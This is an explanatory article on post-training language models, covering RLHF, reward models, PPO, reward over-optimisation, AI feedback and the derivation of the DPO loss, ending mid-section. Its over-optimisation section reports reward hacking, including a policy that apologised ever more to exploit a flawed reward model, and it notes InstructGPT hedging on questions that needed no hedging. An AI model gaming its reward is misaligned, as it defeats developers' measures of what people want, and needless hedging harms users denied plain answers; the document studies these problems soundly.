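# RLHF, direct preference optimisation and chain-of-thought prompting compared: data, cost, capabilities and how they set similar models apart

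## What happens to a language model after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the internet. This phase is called pretraining. Everything afterwards is called post-training, and it shapes how the model answers people. Post-training can turn two identical pretrained models into quite different products, such as a brisk conversational assistant and a system that writes pages of working before it answers.

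Accounts of how this happens often describe three techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison with a simpler training procedure. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer, and involves no training. It has little in common with RLHF and DPO, although the three are often listed together as ways to improve a model.

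### What a base model does

Pretraining produces a network called the base model. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary (often more than 50,000) a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write it as

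$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The probability of an answer to a given prompt works the same way, except that the product runs over the answer's tokens only. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each in the light of the prompt and the tokens before it, the answer as a whole has a probability of 0.36.

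Even good long answers therefore have tiny probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. The absolute figure matters little in practice because training methods compare probabilities, either those of two answers to the same prompt or those that two models give to the same answer. Engineers usually work with logarithms to keep the numbers manageable.

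A high probability means that the text resembles what tends to follow such a prompt in the training documents, not that it is true or useful to the person who typed the prompt. For example, if asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might well continue with similar requests (Fortune, 2022). This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one such request may well list others, but it is useless as an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

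Better prediction would not make a base model behave as developers want, and in one respect it would make the model worse, because it would reproduce people's errors more faithfully. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers, as a faithful imitation of the population roughly would. Similarly, a programming assistant has to recognise common mistakes in order to correct them, but should still write code like the rare good programmer in its training data. On this view, the base model can already produce the behaviour that developers want, along with much that they don't, and post-training selects the behaviour they want.

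Clever prompting can do some of the selecting. A user can put a few worked examples before the request (few-shot prompting), so that the most likely continuation is another example of the same kind. Finding a good prompt takes some effort. To make GPT-3 a fair baseline, two of Ouyang's co-authors each spent an hour looking for the introductory text that would best get the model to follow instructions, and the team used the best one.

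### Imitation, then comparison

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training continues much as before, raising the probability of each successive token in these answers instead of in web pages. For InstructGPT, the family of assistants OpenAI built from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write the answers. The prompts came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers.

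SFT trains a model to imitate example answers token by token, but helpfulness and accuracy are properties of the whole answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal call the token-level objective an indirect proxy for such qualities. They acknowledge that SFT can teach a model to be accurate if the examples show enough accuracy. However, SFT has no way to mark one answer as worse than another. Expert demonstrations are also hard to come by. Many people who couldn't write a good sonnet can pick the better of two, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect.

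Such a judgement gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators can produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two answers. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs because every two answers in it form a pair. Another language model can also do the comparing, and "feedback" in RLHF now often covers both human and model judgements. RLHF uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, while DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly.

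### The policy and its reference model

Both methods use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is another name for the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is now the prompt and $y$ the answer. Each token is an action, and the prompt plus the tokens so far are the situation in which the policy acts.

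A policy trained only to maximise reward can drift far from sensible text. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of this training stage, usually the one that SFT produced. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close to it. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on, so a policy that moves away from them may earn high scores for bad text. Staying close also preserves variety, because an unconstrained policy might settle on a single high-scoring answer.

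The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The formula takes many answers written by the policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each one. If the two models agree, the result is zero. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, with the reference model giving each a probability of 0.5 and the trained policy giving them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two models' roles gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF uses the direction in the formula, which penalises the policy for putting probability where the reference model would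 not, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

Training then aims to maximise the reward minus a multiple of this divergence. A larger multiple, usually written $\beta$, keeps the model closer to the reference model. Standard DPO and the RLHF that produced InstructGPT both include the reference model in the formula that training optimises. Lambert reports that the developers of two recent models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, dropped the penalty towards a reference model from their reinforcement learning.

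### Online and offline training

In online training, the model learns from answers generated by its current version, while in offline training it learns from answers collected beforehand. SFT is offline, and so is DPO in its original form, because its preference pairs are fixed before training starts. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is online, because the policy repeatedly generates answers, receives scores for them and is updated slightly before generating more.

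For InstructGPT, contractors made most of their comparisons before reinforcement learning began, by ranking answers from the SFT models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model extends those judgements to new answers, and RLHF's success depends largely on whether it does so correctly.

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" data strictly means data generated by the current version of the model. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes that people who work on preference training also use the term for answers from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), such as the SFT model. In this looser sense, developers can run DPO offline with on-policy data. They can also repeat the whole cycle with new answers, new judgements and another round of DPO, which brings it closer to online training. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers inside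 a loop of many rounds.

### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

SFT, RLHF and DPO differ in many ways, but all of them alter $\theta$. Chain-of-thought prompting leaves $\theta$ alone and alters $x$.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. How many does he have now? An ordinary few-shot prompt would show the model this question followed by only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also shows the working: two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. When a new question follows several such examples, the most likely continuation is a worked solution ending in an answer. The network runs once for every token it generates, so a longer solution also means more computation before the answer appears.

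Training changes the model itself, so it costs money in advance and then affects every answer the model gives. A chain-of-thought prompt costs almost nothing to prepare, but it affects only one request, and its extra tokens add to the cost of each request that uses it. Without the examples in the prompt, the model behaves as it did before. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore not a training method, and asking whether it is "better" than DPO wrongly assumes that a developer has to choose between them.

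"Chain of thought" also refers to the reasoning text itself, which developers can train a model to write unprompted. They can fine-tune it on written solutions, or use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. The habit of writing out reasoning is then in the model's weights, but researchers can still separate it from the training's other effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested models trained this way by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer, so that the same weights had to answer without the written reasoning.

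Early work on prompting also needs careful interpretation. The GPT-3 versions that Wei and colleagues tested with chain-of-thought prompting were, as far as they could tell, InstructGPT models. The prompting did not change the models' weights, but post-training had apparently already changed them.

### Which models count as similar

Two models are otherwise similar, in the strict sense, if they were trained from the same base model, so any difference between them must come from what was done afterwards. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a current example. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate lines of training from a base model: Think, which reasons at length in writing; Instruct, which is for conversation; and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 checkpoints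 at the seven-billion-weight size, including the base model and the intermediate stages.

The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so the two share a stage of post-training as well as a base model. The finished models are therefore not independent points of comparison.

In a looser sense, models are similar if they have about the same size and architecture and learned from the same kind of data. For instance, *Represented but misread* (2026) covers Qwen3 8B and Apertus 1.5 8B alongside the Olmo models. They are close in size, but different developers pretrained them separately. If two such models behave differently, the cause may lie in pretraining, and details of their post-training can't rule that out. Comparisons between commercial models are usually of this looser kind at best, since outsiders rarely know which base model each one was built on.

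### How the methods arrived, and what there is to compare

RLHF is the oldest of the three. Researchers used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and later to improve summaries. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022. In the same month, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default in the company's paid service, and the full paper followed in March. DPO came out in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most supposedly aligned models had only been through SFT. People did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn. Reasoning models became prominent from late 2024, when developers began to apply RLVR at scale.

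Newer methods have mostly been added to older ones rather than replacing them. According to *Represented but misread*, OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and finished with a further alignment stage. A developer's main choices today are which stages to use, in what order and on what data.

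That decision depends partly on who has to write, rank or check material before a method can start, and how much material is needed. It also depends on cost, which the developer may pay once or the user may pay with every answer. The effect on capabilities is harder to judge. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. That argument depends on the small share, so it doesn't automatically apply to a developer who spends much more on post-training. Whether training for reasoning adds abilities or makes existing ones come out more reliably is still disputed. Combining methods raises two more questions: how far apart two models built from the same base can end up, and how much of the difference between the models people use comes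 from post-training.

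## How RLHF works: a reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. Developers sample several answers to each of many prompts, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then runs automatically. The model being trained, called the policy, generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

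### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed the layer that produces token probabilities from an SFT model, then trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They used a reward model with six billion weights even when the policy had 175 billion, because a smaller network took less compute and training was sometimes unstable with a larger one.

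People supply only comparisons, never scores, so the training needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))\right)}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1 and the probability is 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

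Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each annotator's choice. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. The gradient pushes the two scores apart in the first case and together in the second.

The comparison data are noisy, because InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time and, to save money, most comparisons were each judged by only one person. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used in training. The reward model therefore predicted a new contractor's choice almost as often as another contractor would have agreed with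 it.

Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight different pairs. Because of this repetition, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem. It also reduced computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

### Reward minus a penalty

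Written out for a single prompt, the objective of reward minus a KL penalty is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into minimising the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution

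$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the objective. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

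Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The better answer's weight is $0.5 \times e^2$, or about 3.69, and the other's stays at 0.5, so the better answer gets 88% of the probability. The average reward is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.16, which leaves 0.72. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.35, which leaves only 0.65.

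A smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which produces a more extreme policy. The table shows the better answer's final probability for several values of $\beta$, both when the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability and when it assigns the better one only 1%.

| $\beta$ | Reference probability 50% | Reference probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.6% |
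| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The right-hand column bears on whether RLHF can teach a model anything new. In this idealised form, RLHF only redistributes probability among answers that the reference model could already produce, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward. At moderate values of $\beta$, a good answer that the reference model rarely gives remains rare. But a small $\beta$ can turn a one-in-a-hundred answer into the usual one, which a user would have trouble telling apart from a new ability.

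Developers can't compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. To approximate it in experiments, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 8,192 answers to each test prompt from the reference model and reweighted them by the exponential factor. Doing this for every user request would take far too much computation, so developers instead use reinforcement learning to move the policy's weights towards the optimum.

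### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The main difficulty in applying PPO to language is working out which token choices helped and which hurt, because the policy chooses every token but the reward model scores only the finished answer.

PPO estimates each token's contribution with a value network, also called a critic, which takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the answer turned out than the value network had predicted. If the prediction was 0.4 and the rest of the answer earned 0.9, the advantage is roughly 0.5, and training makes the token more likely. If the rest earned 0.1, the advantage is about −0.3, and training makes the token less likely. In practice, implementations blend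 the final reward with the value network's later predictions, which makes the estimates steadier but also brings in any errors in those predictions. Training applies the penalty for drifting from the reference model at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

PPO also limits the size of each update. The policy changes slightly while it is learning from a batch, so the answers in that batch soon come from a slightly outdated version. For each token, PPO calculates the ratio $f_t$ of its current probability to its probability under that older version, and maximises

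$$\min\left(f_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(f_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.12 brings no further gain in that update. If it is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 0.08. Clipping thus restrains the policy relative to its own recent past, whereas the KL penalty restrains its total drift from the SFT model.

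This setup requires up to four networks in memory: the policy and value networks, which are being trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this machinery language models need. PPO uses clipping to guard against large, erratic updates, which are common when a system starts from random behaviour. But after SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made little difference.

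They then tried REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, which treats the whole answer as one action and needs no value network. It beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across their models and their dialogue and summarisation datasets. A variant called RLOO did better still. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the first answer gets a signal of +0.6, the second gets zero and the third gets −0.6. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers use to train reasoning models, uses a similar comparison. PPO is therefore only one way to do the reinforcement learning in RLHF.

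### What InstructGPT gained and lost

InstructGPT is the standard historical example of the full pipeline. OpenAI trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, and asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. They preferred the largest version's answers to those of the same GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt.

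These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. The comparison with the 175-billion-weight SFT model, which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, is a fairer measure of what RLHF added. Ouyang and colleagues also checked two possible sources of bias. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The gains also went beyond tone. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

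However, RLHF made the model worse at some things. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. The team called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to add a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text:

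$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text $z$. Including this text reduced the drops in performance on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, although it still trailed on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Raising $\beta$ instead worked less well. It lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores, which suggests that keeping the model close to the SFT model isn't enough to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

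InstructGPT also tended to hedge unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their own labelling instructions, which told contractors to reward humility. If so, the reward model had learned the preference correctly, and the policy applied it to questions that didn't call for it.

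### Reward over-optimisation

A more general problem is that, with too much optimisation, the answers get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people want.

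Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used InstructGPT's six-billion-weight reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then use the gold model to score the results at any point.

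They did the optimising in two ways, by PPO and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise, flatten and fall. To take made-up values, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and has lost all its gains by 16. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted what happened at 60,000.

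One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100, the small model's highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, at 0.90, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions don't follow the average curve closely. The pothole answer is also a reminder that the gold model was itself only a reward model, so the experiment measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out any gap between the larger one and human judgement.

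Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

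Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better within the training data, for example, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the regions where its errors are large and positive. Random error can't explain the decline by itself, because if the score were the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing higher scores would still improve the answers, only by less than the scores suggest.

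This also happens outside artificial set-ups. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until the training run collapsed. Lambert recounts an earlier test in which researchers split a dataset of real human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used to train the policy no longer carried over to the other one.

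### How developers limit it

Lambert reports that the KL penalty is still the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, although some developers have dropped it from their reinforcement learning. Its benefit is less clear. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy trained with the penalty had no better gold score than an unpenalised policy at the same KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the original model without improving the changes it makes.

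A developer then needs to know how far is too far. Aouad and colleagues relate the answer to the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The limit on drift should therefore rise with the logarithm of $M$. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one invites over-optimisation. The returns to data diminish quickly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

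The experiments rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human preferences.

Developers can also keep the reward model up to date by collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retraining, so that its training data covers those answers. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that splitting the same total drift into $k$ such rounds adds an amount proportional to $\log k$ to the final gold score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a continuous version, in which the reward model also receives the policy's internal activations and adapts as they change.

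Other methods average several reward models or lower the scores of answers unlike the training data. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that developers need to combine approaches. Restraining the policy doesn't fix an unreliable reward model, and even a better reward model will fail if the policy is optimised against it hard enough. The reward score can't show when the reward model has failed, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished model with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

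### AI judges and written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, rather than a person, does the comparing. The main attraction is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

The approach became known through Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them in two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles (such as whether the answer encourages violence) and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, developers fine-tune the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model reads a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the better one. Early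 versions compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, while current models usually write out their reasoning first. RLHF then continues as usual. As Srivastava and Aggarwal point out, this reduces the cost of labelling but not of the computing that reinforcement learning needs.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. For instance, language models tend to prefer their own answers to other models'. The difference matters for over-optimisation because random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a consistent bias doesn't, and a policy can learn to exploit it. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of their labels, the achievable improvement still grew with the data in much the same way.

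Since late 2024, developers have also used AI judges with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture and period, as well as clear writing. The judge checks the answer against the rubric, and training uses the result as the reward. Lambert reports that this has produced meaningful improvements in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, where a program often can't check the answer.

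AI feedback has not completely replaced human labels. Some early studies found that it could, but they mostly tested chat. Later work that included reasoning tasks got the best results by sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models use a mixture of human preferences and model judgements. According to Lambert, companies still regard human data as a major competitive advantage, although no published study has established what it adds. He suggests newcomers start with AI feedback and expect to add human labels as their operation grows.

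## How direct preference optimisation works

DPO uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as RLHF, but it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The shortcut comes from the formula for RLHF's ideal policy. In RLHF, developers start with a reward and search for the policy that is best for it. The formula also works in reverse, giving for any policy a reward for which that policy would be best. Developers can therefore turn a loss that measures how well a reward fits people's choices into a loss on the policy itself.

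### Deriving the loss

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is the reference model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term compares the answer's probability under the optimal policy with its probability under the reference model. The second contains $Z(x)$, which developers can't compute. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. With $y_c$ as the chosen answer and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the subtraction removes $Z(x)$:

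$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The earlier example with two possible answers illustrates the reversal. The rewards were 1 and 0, $\beta$ was 0.5, and the optimal policy moved the answers from 50% each to 88% and 12%. Calculating $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from those probabilities gives about 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the other. These values differ by 1, as the original rewards did, and only the difference affects the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent of this form, which differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. They call $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$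 the implicit reward.

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Let $\Delta_c$ be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model,

$$\Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

and let $\Delta_r$ be the same for the rejected answer. The loss is then

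$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. This is an ordinary classification loss, in which the task is to predict which of two answers the annotator chose. Each pair requires only four numbers: the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model.

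In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion weights, DPO did at least as well as PPO. For example, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### What the loss responds to

The quantity inside the logistic function, $\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)$, is called the margin. Training starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

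Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\right)\left(\nabla_\theta \Delta_c - \nabla_\theta \Delta_r\right)\right]$$

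Because training moves against the gradient, the term $\nabla_\theta \Delta_c$ pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the term $\nabla_\theta \Delta_r$ pushes the rejected answer's down. The factor in front weights each pair. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. For a pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, it is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, even on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

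Making rejected answers less likely has less obvious effects than making chosen ones more likely, because it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two halves of the gradient and measured, at checkpoints throughout a DPO run, whether each moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On new prompts similar to the training ones, most of the movement towards those answers came from the half that raises chosen answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the half that lowers rejected answers first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them. They suggest that this helps DPO generalise beyond its training prompts, but the measurement doesn't show whether the final answers were any better.

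### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 6. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5, so the loss is again 0.474, even though the chosen answer is now only 37% as likely as it was before training.

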